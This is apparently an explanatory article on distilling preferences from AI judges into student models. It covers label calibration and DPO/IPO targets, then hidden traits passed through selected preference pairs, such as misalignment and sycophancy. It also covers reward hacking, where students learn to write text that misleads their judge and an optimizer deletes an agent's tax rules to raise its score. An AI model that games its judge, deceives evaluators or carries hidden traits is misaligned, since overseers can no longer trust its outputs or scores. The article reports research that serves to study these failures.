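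Even with 16 examples from the new task, the average error fell only from 39 points to 25. The judges assessed single answers rather than pairs, and each result rests on 24 test questions, so the exact figures may not apply to preference labels. The results still suggest that developers should calibrate a teacher on the kind of data it will label.

### What a label asks of the student

Suppose a teacher prefers answer A to answer B with probability $q$. A soft label records $q$, while a hard label records only that A won. With a soft label, the DPO loss is an average of the losses for the two possible verdicts:

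$$-q\log\sigma(\beta h)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-\beta h),\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}$$

The log-ratio gap $h$ measures how far training has moved the student towards A and away from B. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta h)=q$, which gives

$$h=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The table shows this target for $\beta=0.1$, along with the target for IPO, a method explained below.

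| Label $q$ | Gap DPO asks for | Gap IPO asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 1 (hard label) | infinite | 5.0 |

A gap of 8.5 multiplies the student's odds of writing A rather than B by about 4,800. The change to each token is much smaller, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If both answers are 200 tokens long, even a gap of 46 only requires making each token of A about 12% more likely and each token of B about 11% less likely. With a hard label, however, the loss keeps falling no matter how large the gap gets, even if the teacher thought A was only slightly better.

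The effect of a teacher's confidence on the student depends largely on how developers turn probabilities into hard labels. Suppose a teacher gives one kind of answer a 70% chance of being better in each of 100 similar pairs. If developers draw each label at random with those odds, that kind of answer wins about 70 times and loses about 30, and a student that treats the pairs alike would learn roughly the 70% preference. But developers usually take the likelier verdict, so that kind of answer wins all 100 times. Under this rule, a teacher that favours formatted answers with only 55% confidence would mark the formatted answer as chosen every time.

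Soft labels avoid this only if the teacher's probabilities are calibrated. If the teacher assigns 99% to rankings it gets right 75% of the time, the student is trained toward a gap of 46 where 11 would be justified. If all the teacher's log-odds are too large by the same factor $k$, then by the formula the ideal student is the same one that correct soft labels would give with $\beta$ divided by $k$. In this example $k$ is about 4.2, so a developer who sets $\beta=0.1$ is in effect training with 0.024. Random flips, by contrast, act roughly like a higher $\beta$.

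Capping the labels limits the damage from overconfidence. *Constitutional AI* capped them at 60%, so no label implied a reward gap larger than 0.41. A label of 99% implies a gap of 4.6.

### A target with a limit

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the infinite target to the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, A always beats B only if the difference in reward is infinite, so the ideal student never writes B, whatever the value of $\beta$. The term meant to keep the student near the reference policy then no longer does so.

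A preference can look unanimous in the dataset even when it isn't. If A would win 80% of comparisons against B but the dataset contains only one or two of them, A may well have won them all. A separate reward model offers some protection against this, because developers normally regularise it or stop training it before its rewards grow too large. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks that protection, although developers can still stop training early.

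The researchers' alternative is identity preference optimization (IPO). DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning, so raising a preference from 95% to 98% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%. IPO maximises the probability of winning instead, which can't exceed one. Its loss for a pair with a hard label is

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the target gap is 5, and the loss rises again if the student exceeds it. When verdicts on similar pairs conflict, the best gap is the average of the opposing targets, $(2q-1)/(2\beta)$, where $q$ is the share of wins.

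The limit controls how far a verdict can move the student, but a confident mistake still sets a target gap of 5 in the wrong direction. Overconfidence also still has some effect, because a label of 0.99 sets a target gap about twice as large as a label of 0.75 does, compared with more than four times as large under DPO.

### Soft labels in trained students

Lee and colleagues trained their reward models on soft labels, such as 60% to 40%. They averaged the teacher's probabilities over both orders of the two summaries, which cancelled out any confidence that came only from position. For example, if a teacher gives whichever summary comes first a 99% chance of being better, the averaged label is 50% for each, which means no preference. Their students did about as well as those trained on human labels, but that comparison doesn't show how much the soft labels contributed.

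*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares hard and soft labels more directly. The teacher was PaLM 2 Large and the student a much smaller PaLM 2 model. On popular preference datasets, the teacher's labels were mostly between 0.95 and 1, so soft labels barely differed from hard ones. To get more labels in the middle of the range, the researchers built more closely matched pairs of answers, partly from PaLM 2 Large's own.

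They tested the soft DPO loss given above, known as conservative DPO, and a new one called geometric DPO:

$$-\log\sigma\big((2q-1)\,\beta h\big)$$

In geometric DPO, the soft label sets the strength of the push rather than a target for the gap, which still has no upper limit. A label of 0.5 has no effect, and at the start of training a label of 0.7 has 40% of the effect of a hard label. The table shows how often the student's answer beat one from PaLM 2 Large.

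| Training | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | Everyday planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 62.6% | 62.8% | 47.7% |
| DPO, hard labels | 86.2% | 75.4% | 83.2% |
| Conservative DPO, soft labels | 83.3% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Geometric DPO, soft labels | 88.9% | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| IPO, hard labels | 91.1% | 80.4% | 56.2% |

Conservative DPO, which follows the teacher's probabilities most closely, did slightly worse than hard labels on dialogue and much worse on planning. The researchers attribute this to the student always choosing its most likely next token during testing. Suppose the SFT model is 10,000 times more likely to write B than A, and the teacher prefers A with 70% confidence. The soft label multiplies the odds in A's favour by 4,800, so B remains more likely and the student's output may not change. By this reasoning, a smaller $\beta$ should help, since it widens every target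 gap.

Hard labels left the student poor at predicting the teacher's preferences on pairs unlike those in training, a weakness the win rates don't measure. The DPO student's implicit reward predicted the teacher's preference correctly on 94% of planning pairs like those in training, but on only 62% of pairs containing GPT-4 answers and 66% of pairs containing GPT-3.5 answers. Conservative DPO had the best average accuracy on this test, even though it produced the worst plans of the three DPO versions. A student can therefore learn to predict the teacher's preferences well without writing the answers the teacher prefers.

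IPO was best on dialogue but barely better than the SFT model on planning, so a limited target isn't always an advantage. PaLM 2 Large both supplied the labels and judged the outputs, so all these win rates measure how well each method matches the teacher's preferences. Human raters might rank the methods differently.

### Weighting pairs by confidence

Afzali and colleagues weight each pair by $2q-1$, which has exactly the same effect at the start of training as geometric DPO. They used a reward model to measure the students' average win rate over the SFT model on three datasets. With DPO, weighting raised the win rate from 57.9% to 60.3% for a 13-billion-parameter student and from 74.8% to 75.6% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The gains were larger with IPO, at 3.6 and 3.5 points.

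These gains probably come partly from better labels, not from weighting alone. The unweighted comparison followed Tao and Li's recipe, which trains the teacher differently. In a separate test, teachers trained that way matched human labels on about 55% of pairs, compared with 65% for the new teachers.

A comparison of four weighting formulas is more informative because it used the same teacher throughout. The weight $2q-1$ produced an average win rate of 72.7%, compared with 69.4% for $q$. Using $q$ gives a pair the teacher rates at 50% half the weight of a pair it is certain about, whereas $2q-1$ gives it none. Weighting also did better than dropping the less confident pairs. Each method was run only once, so differences of a few points may be partly due to chance.

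Weighting pairs by the teacher's confidence can help even when the confidence figures are wrong, as long as the teacher is more confident on the pairs it gets right. Temperature scaling can turn 99% into 75%, but it never changes which of two verdicts the teacher is more confident in, so a badly calibrated teacher may still put the pairs in a useful order.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for relying on order. One version of DPO used the difference between the two scores in each UltraFeedback pair directly as a margin, so a pair with a larger difference required a larger reward gap. Another version kept only which of two pairs had the larger difference, and the student had to give that pair a larger implicit reward gap than the other.

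Students trained only on the order of the teacher's rankings predicted held-out preferences about eight percentage points better than the best alternative. A version that compared random pairs predicted preferences less well but wrote better answers. The methods also differ in other ways, so the order may not explain the whole gain.

But order isn't enough for weighting by $2q-1$, because overconfidence squeezes the weights together. The table applies the earlier distortion, in which a teacher that is right 75% of the time says 99%, to three kinds of pair:

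| Teacher is right | Teacher says | Weight it should get | Weight it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The clearest pairs should count four times as much as the most doubtful ones, but an overconfident teacher makes them count less than one and a half times as much. As overconfidence grows, all the weights approach one and the method approaches ordinary DPO. Afzali and colleagues call their weight "well-calibrated" and point out that it lies between 0 and 1, but a weight in that range can still be badly calibrated. Their teachers may have been better calibrated than a prompted judge, because they learned from human labels with a loss that penalises confident mistakes.

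A teacher's probabilities can also rank answers poorly. In Afrin and Shihab's main experiment, the judge gave a correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a teacher is most confident when one answer is much longer, weighting by confidence would strengthen its length bias.

### The student's own stated confidence

So far, confidence has meant the teacher's certainty about its labels. The student can also become more confident in its answers to users, but this may have a different cause. A teacher's preference for answers that sound certain need not depend on how well calibrated the teacher is.

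*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) asked models to answer questions and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. Models trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ratings, while their SFT versions used more of the scale. The researchers then made two copies of each answer and added a high confidence rating to one and a low rating to the other. Reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy above the other, even when the dataset marked the answer as rejected.

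Higher confidence didn't always mean worse calibration. For Llama 3 8B, PPO lowered the calibration error in nine of twelve tests, often because accuracy rose enough to justify more confidence. The results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, show the difference:

| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer gets the higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 20.8 points | 59% |
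| PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 points | 58% |
| PPO, with some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 22.2 points | 51% |
| PPO with corrected rewards | 77.0% | 4.6 points | 58% |

The last column compares the model's ratings on a question it answered correctly and one it got wrong, so 50% would mean the ratings carry no information. In the third row, the student stated its confidence during training, and the reward model scored that confidence along with the answer. The student's ratings came to carry almost no information, as one would expect if the reward model rewards high ratings regardless of accuracy.

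The correction in the last row removes the stated confidence before scoring the answer. It then rewards high confidence if the answer scores above a running average and penalises it if the answer scores below. The correction greatly reduced the calibration error but didn't make the student better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from bringing the student's overall confidence closer to its accuracy.

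These experiments suggest that the reward model is systematically biased. They don't show that overconfident labels make a student state higher confidence, because none of them changed how confident the teacher's labels were.

The bias also affects ordinary wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. In the human preference data, annotators also marked down expressions of doubt. They didn't favour expressions of certainty, which were slightly more common in rejected answers than in chosen ones. Training on such preferences can teach a student to leave out "I'm not sure" even when it would be accurate.

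## Can rankings pass on traits that are not visible in the data?

People can check preference pairs for a bias towards length or bold type, but other traits can pass between models without leaving anything a reader would notice. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. According to a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, this didn't happen reliably when the student and teacher had different base models.

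In that experiment, the teacher wrote the training text, and a list of numbers can hold hundreds of bits of information. But a teacher that only ranks answers contributes one bit per pair. Three studies from 2026 tested whether a trait can still reach the student through labels, the choice of pairs, or a judge's scores.

### A judge that loves cats

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) had a neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B write five continuations of each list of numbers. A second copy, told that it loved a particular animal, acted as judge. The researchers measured how much this instruction changed the probability the judge gave each continuation, rather than asking it for a verdict. They marked the continuation with the largest increase as chosen and the one with the smallest as rejected.

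They trained one student with DPO on these labels and another on the same pairs with every label reversed. Both students saw the same text, so any consistent difference between them had to come from the labels. A control student learned from a judge with no favourite animal. They then asked each student to pick its favourite of five animals, in many wordings, and recorded the probability it gave to the judge's favourite. The table shows how much this probability shifted relative to a control, alongside the shifts from Cloud and colleagues' original method.

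| Judge's favourite | Original method (teacher writes the numbers) | DPO on the judge's labels | DPO on reversed labels | Gap between the two DPO students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +6.52 | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Lion | +1.40 | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Panda | +4.64 | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |

The gaps for cats and lions are much larger than the shifts from the original method, but each gap combines two shifts in opposite directions. Measured against the control alone, the judge's labels had a slightly smaller effect than teacher-written numbers for cats, a much larger one for lions, and almost none for pandas. The researchers suspect the result depends on how strongly the judge favored each animal to begin with.

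In a second round, the trained students wrote new lists for the judge to rank. Under supervised fine-tuning, the gap between the two students grew for all three animals, though it never exceeded 3.72. Under DPO, it shrank from 13.34 to 8.24 for cats and from 13.24 to 9.58 for lions. The paper's claim that the effect strengthens over successive rounds therefore holds only for supervised fine-tuning.

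Magistrali and colleagues also tried a setup closer to ordinary judging. They showed the judge two lists in both orders and asked which better reflected its "inner preferences". They then compared a student trained on the judge's labels with one trained on the reversed labels. If the trait had passed through, the first student should have given the judge's favourite animal a higher probability than the second did on well over half of the questions. It did so on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas.

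The labels had an effect despite the 0% figure. The two students differed clearly, but in the wrong direction, so something other than the judge's favourite animal must have separated them. A judge that had also acquired its preference through training did better for lions (84%) and pandas (62%), but not for cats (2%). Even this test was unusually favourable to transfer, because the prompt asked about the judge's own preferences rather than the quality of the answers.

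### Correct labels, selected pairs

A dataset can also pass on a trait without anyone changing a label. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) started with Tulu 2.5, a public collection of preference pairs for training helpful assistants. They used a selector model to find pairs whose existing order fit a chosen trait. They also removed examples directly related to the trait, according to lecture slides by Shetty (2026), one of the researchers. If the trait was a love of elephants, for instance, no remaining pair mentioned elephants.

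Students trained with DPO on the selected pairs showed the trait without being told to. Some brought up an animal when answering unrelated questions. In one of Shetty's examples, a student explaining household budgets compares large unexpected bills to an "elephant in the bushes". Some replied in a foreign language, although all their training pairs were in English, and others answered like a ruler who wanted to subordinate humanity. The selected pairs also affected students from model families other than the selector's.

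Two other groups have reproduced the effect. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) trained five students on pairs that a 1-billion-parameter model had selected for sycophancy or misalignment. The selected pairs increased the trait more than random pairs did, and four of the five students were different models from the selector. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found the effect in other preference datasets, including one built from Stack Exchange answers.

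### Many weak correlations

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain these results with a simplified picture of a language model. Imagine a table with a row for every instruction $s$ and a column for every combination of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. Each cell holds the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that answer under that instruction. The table is astronomically large, but earlier research found that about 10,000 numbers per row and per column are enough to approximate most of it:

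$$\log P(y\mid x,s)\approx\langle \phi(s),\psi(x,y)\rangle$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the list of numbers for the instruction and $\psi(x,y)$ the list for the prompt and answer. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In this picture, an instruction such as "you love owls" moves the model from $\phi(\varnothing)$, its position without an instruction, in the direction

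$$v=\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing)$$

Training on a preference pair also pushes the model in some direction. That push usually has a small component along $v$ or against it, even if neither answer has anything to do with owls.

In ordinary data, these components largely cancel out, but a biased judge or a particular selection of pairs can leave a net push in one direction. Suppose, for illustration, that the components along $v$ average 0.02 per pair, with a standard deviation of 1. If they follow a bell curve, about 51% of pairs push towards the trait and 49% away from it, an imbalance nobody could detect by reading the pairs. Over 25,000 pairs, the expected total is 500, and chance typically shifts it by only about 158.

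The slight preference for formatted answers accumulated in the same way, but a developer could detect it by counting headings. In lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) explain that inspecting single examples can be misleading because each pair may look harmless while the sum of thousands points strongly in one direction.

Aden-Ali and colleagues also prove that if a student comes close to minimising the DPO loss on the selected pairs, the changes in its preferences correlate with those the instruction would have caused. The theorem assumes that the selector is nearly the same model as the student before training, and that training hardly changes $\psi$. To cover transfer to another model family, it must also assume that both families have a similar $\psi$.

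Research on number lists suggests that different models have enough in common for traits to pass between them, though not equally well. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture. The strength of this transfer could change greatly when the teacher and student swapped roles. A common origin therefore isn't necessary, though transfer is usually strongest between models that share one.

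*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also treats the trait as a single direction, but in the model's internal activations. Feng and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether these effects have the same cause.

The experiments by Feng and colleagues also cast doubt on the obvious defence of using a higher $\beta$ to keep the student closer to its starting point. With selected pairs, raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the hidden trait, while at 0.02 the student barely acquired it. The researchers suggest that a higher $\beta$ favours simple changes, and that adopting one trait is a simpler way to fit thousands of pairs than memorising them separately. They tuned the learning rate in each case to produce the strongest trait, so ordinary settings might not show the same pattern.

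### Through a judge's scores

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, studied training against a live judge, where the student trains only on its own writing and the scores it receives. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, instructed or fine-tuned to favour a particular animal. The students, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers, and the rules blocked the names of the animals being tested. The judge scored each list by the log-probability it gave that list, and GRPO trained the student on these scores for 80 steps.

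Training on a judge's rankings can shift a student's preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs, with the same starting weights and prompts but with judges that preferred different animals, such as elephants and tigers. They then measured how far the two students' preferences between those animals diverged.

The experiment had 48 combinations: two students, two ways of biasing the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. The researchers excluded two combinations because too few of the lists followed the rules. In 17 of the 48, they found transfer in the judges' direction at a 5% false-discovery rate, which means that no more than about one in twenty such findings should be due to chance. In two combinations, they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the judges, and the transfer disappeared.

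The shifts were small. Kim and Choi explain that a transfer score of 0.035 means the odds of naming one animal over the other differ by a factor of 1.07 between the two students. If one student is equally likely to name either animal, the other names the favoured one about 52% of the time. In one cell the factor was about 1.18, but the student's sampled choices moved by only 0.0015.

To explain why some cells showed transfer and others didn't, Kim and Choi consider a single training step. Let $d(c)$ be half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for a list $c$. Let $k(c)$ be the amount by which reinforcing that list would shift the student's preference towards the first animal. To a first approximation, the step moves the two students apart in proportion to

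$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(d(c),k(c)\big)$$

The covariance is positive if the lists that the first judge scores higher than the second judge does are also the ones that push the student towards the first judge's animal. From this, the researchers derive four stages, each of which can fail:

1. **Emission:** the judge's favourite animal must affect its scores. This happened in 45 of the 46 remaining cells. Judges preferred invented words that shared letters with the animal's name. With numbers, each animal came with a preference for larger or smaller ones, unrelated to the animal's real size.
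2. **Absorption:** the lists that gain from the judge's bias must be ones that move the student's preference in the same direction. If $d$ and $k$ are unrelated, the judge's bias has no consistent effect on that preference.
3. **Transfer:** the small pushes must accumulate over many steps, even as the two students begin to write different lists.
4. **Behaviour:** the shift must reach the answers that the student would actually give.

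Telling a judge that it hated an animal left most of its number preferences unchanged. So at the first stage, much of the signal comes from the instruction naming the animal, and little comes from the judge's attitude toward the animal.

Judges from the other model family also scored lists differently depending on their favourite animal, but they favoured different lists. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from these judges and attribute this to the absorption stage. Such small effects are easy to miss, so the result doesn't rule out transfer.

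Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and found that these traits could appear in the student's answers. Measurements of the early stages, taken before training, helped predict where this would happen, so developers could use them to screen a judge.

### How much this matters in practice

There is little evidence that hidden traits pass through the verdicts developers normally collect. The students in these studies had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers had deliberately given the judges or selectors a trait. The clearest effects also relied on the probabilities that a model gave to the words or numbers in each answer, which a verdict alone doesn't include.

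*Constitutional AI* and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* took their labels from the probabilities of the verdict. The ETH Zurich team's more realistic judge worked similarly and did not reliably pass on its preference. Choosing a judge from a different model family seems a sensible precaution when training on scores, though the selected pairs show that traits can still pass between families.

The risk is probably greater in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, this method transferred traits more consistently and with less training than fine-tuning on the teacher's text did.

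A hidden trait has also spread in a real training pipeline, but it came mainly from the models that wrote the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model, after answering a factual question correctly, switched to a wrong answer when told that it was wrong. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it.

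The researchers found no examples of this behaviour in the preference data. Users corrected a fact in only 11 of the multi-turn conversations, where they were usually asking for a legitimate update, and both answers complied.

Most of the increase came from the pairs labelled by model size. Qwen3-32B, which wrote all the chosen answers in those pairs, gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. A student trained only on these pairs gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Across students trained on 15 such pairings of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates.

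Pairs judged by GPT-4.1 increased sycophancy less than half as much as the full dataset did. The judge may not have favoured sycophancy. Larger models tend to write better answers and also to give in to users more often, so a judge that picks the better answer often picks the one from the more sycophantic model. A correct ranking can therefore pass on an unwanted trait. Drawing answers from many models probably weakens the effect. Tülu 3 did this, and its sycophancy fell slightly after DPO.

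### Recovering a hidden trait from the data

Since individual pairs reveal so little, Hu and colleagues look for an instruction that explains the dataset as a whole. Suppose a teacher wrote the answers under a hidden instruction $s^*$. If the original model receives some other instruction $s$, its average loss when predicting those answers is

$$\mathcal L(s)=\mathcal L(s^*)+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)\Big]$$

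The last term is never negative, so on average no instruction can predict the data better than the true one. Nobody can test every possible instruction, so their method, SALVE, first replaces the instruction with a block of adjustable numbers and tunes them, without changing the model, until the model predicts the data well. It then prompts the same model to put the tuned instruction into words. Because its replies are unreliable, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time and keeps the versions that best predict the data.

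Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on lists of numbers written by teacher models that favored one of four animals. SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that it builds on did so in 17, and seven other versions of common prompt-search methods never did. SALVE also recovered traits from lists that had barely changed the student trained on them. Changing the training method could make these traits appear in a student, so testing one student doesn't show that a dataset is safe to reuse.

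For preference data, SALVE searches for the instruction that gives the lowest DPO loss. The researchers ran it three times with each of five models, on the pairs selected for sycophancy or misalignment. A language model read each recovered instruction and made five guesses about how training on the data would change a model's behaviour. Another model checked whether any guess matched the hidden trait. For almost every model, at least one run produced an instruction that revealed the trait in most of these checks, while instructions recovered from random pairs almost never did.

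Some of the recovered text was invented. One instruction recovered from the sycophancy data included a promise to give only compliments, followed by an invented line about being very judgmental about carbs. The tests also used datasets built to contain one main trait. Real preference data may teach many things at once, and a single recovered instruction might reveal only the strongest.

Removing a trait can be harder than finding it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied a harmful behaviour that had appeared by itself during DPO training of OLMo 2. It ranked the training pairs by their apparent contribution to the behaviour, removed or reversed the top 30,000, and retrained the model. In the study of Olmo 3's sycophancy, researchers used the same kind of ranking to remove up to 60,000 pairs, but this had little effect, although the method had worked for other behaviours. Students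 trained on the size-based pairs that best fitted sycophancy were also hardly more sycophantic than students trained on random pairs from the same data. The signal was apparently spread across the whole dataset, so there was no small group of bad pairs to delete.

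## Why can a student please its judge while getting worse?

Training rewards a student for whatever its judge scores highly, including answers the judge overrates by mistake. At first, the student can usually raise its score most easily by giving better answers. Later, it may find answers that score well for the wrong reasons, and the quality of its answers can then fall while its score keeps rising. Researchers call training past that point overoptimization, and many call the resulting behaviour reward hacking.

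Suppose a judge is reliable except that it scores one unusual kind of bad answer a point higher than good ones. If the SFT model writes that kind once in a thousand answers, a test on 1,000 of its answers would contain about one, and the judge would look nearly perfect. But in the formula for the ideal student with $\beta=0.1$, a one-point lead multiplies the odds of that kind of answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the student would write it 96% of the time.

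This can also happen without any training. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. With $n=1{,}000$, the odd kind of answer would be chosen on 63% of prompts.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a small real case in which a program was rewriting an AI agent's instructions to improve the agent's score from a judge. A reversed label made the agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses look like errors, so the program deleted the tax rules. The agent's score then rose, even though it did its job worse. The same kind of search exploited the reward behind ChatGPT's goblins, though with less harm.

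### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers had often seen this effect by 2022, but collecting enough human judgements to measure it carefully was too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, and then optimised a language model against each of them.

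The small reward model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$\text{true gain}=d\,(a-c\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the answers have moved from the starting model's, and $a$ and $c$ are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at $d=a/2c$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the second $d$, and both the rise and the fall take longer.

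Random error in the judge's scores would not by itself make the student worse. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then a higher score always means higher expected quality. When the noise varies as much as the quality does, each extra point of score brings half a point of true quality on average. Quality can fall only if the judge's errors follow a different pattern, for instance if they are concentrated among the highest-scoring answers.

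Larger reward models and more labels both raised the peak gold score. A KL penalty, the $\beta$ term in the usual objective, acted like stopping early: it kept the student from moving as far from its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result could depend on their settings.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it follows nearly the same curve when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline.

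### How far can more labels take a student?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. They treat the quality of each answer as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons can include at most $2M$ different answers, so on average nobody who learns from it can do better than picking the best of $2M$ draws. The best of many draws improves very slowly as their number grows. The full bound is

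$$\text{true gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The allowed divergence should therefore grow in step with $\log(pM)$. If it is smaller, some of the information in the labels goes unused, and if it is larger, the student risks exploiting the judge's errors.

To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% over that range. The pattern held when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

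A curve based on $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but curves proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse. These experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and didn't train any students.

### Judges that agree with the gold standard

Many newer judges are language models that reason in writing before they give a score, and they do better on fixed tests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, tested whether training with these judges also produces better students.

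The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored answers in the Tülu 3 preference data on a scale of 0 to 9, and Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters were trained on about 164,000 of these examples. Non-reasoning judges learned to give a score immediately. Reasoning judges, which went up to 8 billion parameters, learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning as well as its scores. A round of GRPO then rewarded them for scores close to the gold standard's.

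Each judge then supplied the reward for training three student chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, with GRPO. The students trained for up to 1,200 steps on prompts that the judges had not seen. During training, the judge and the gold standard both scored the students' answers to 1,000 further prompts.

The table compares some of the judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha on 738 fixed examples, where 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement.

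| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Students' gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, imitates the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, imitates the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

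Most students of the non-reasoning judges ended up with the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Under the gold standard, every one of them improved at first and then got worse. With a larger judge, students peaked higher and declined later, but they still declined. Rubrics that the gold standard wrote for each prompt didn't prevent the decline either. The researchers also tried four KL penalty strengths with the 14B judge and the Llama student, and the student declined each time.

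Students of the 4B and 8B reasoning judges scored much better, but when the researchers read their answers, they found that these students had learned to write text that misleads judges instead of doing what the user asked. Their gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 was the judge, one Llama student scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3, a far stronger model. The gold-standard judge still gave such answers high scores after its instructions were rewritten to warn against them.

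A judge's agreement with the gold standard on fixed answers therefore did not predict how training would turn out. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the gold standard more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet its student's gold-standard scores fell while those of the 4B judge's students kept rising. As in Lamparth and colleagues' proof about bias corrections, the outcome depends on answers that the student writes only after training.

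Judges that learned to reason without seeing the gold standard's reasoning still led to the usual decline, so the researchers conclude that access to that reasoning is essential. Another possible explanation is that a judge that copies the gold standard's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so the same answers fool both. This can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4.1 was also fooled and had no part in the training.

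The study had no human ratings of the students. Its evidence that students of non-reasoning judges got worse comes from gpt-oss-120b's scores, which the study also shows can be badly wrong.

### When the student is its own judge

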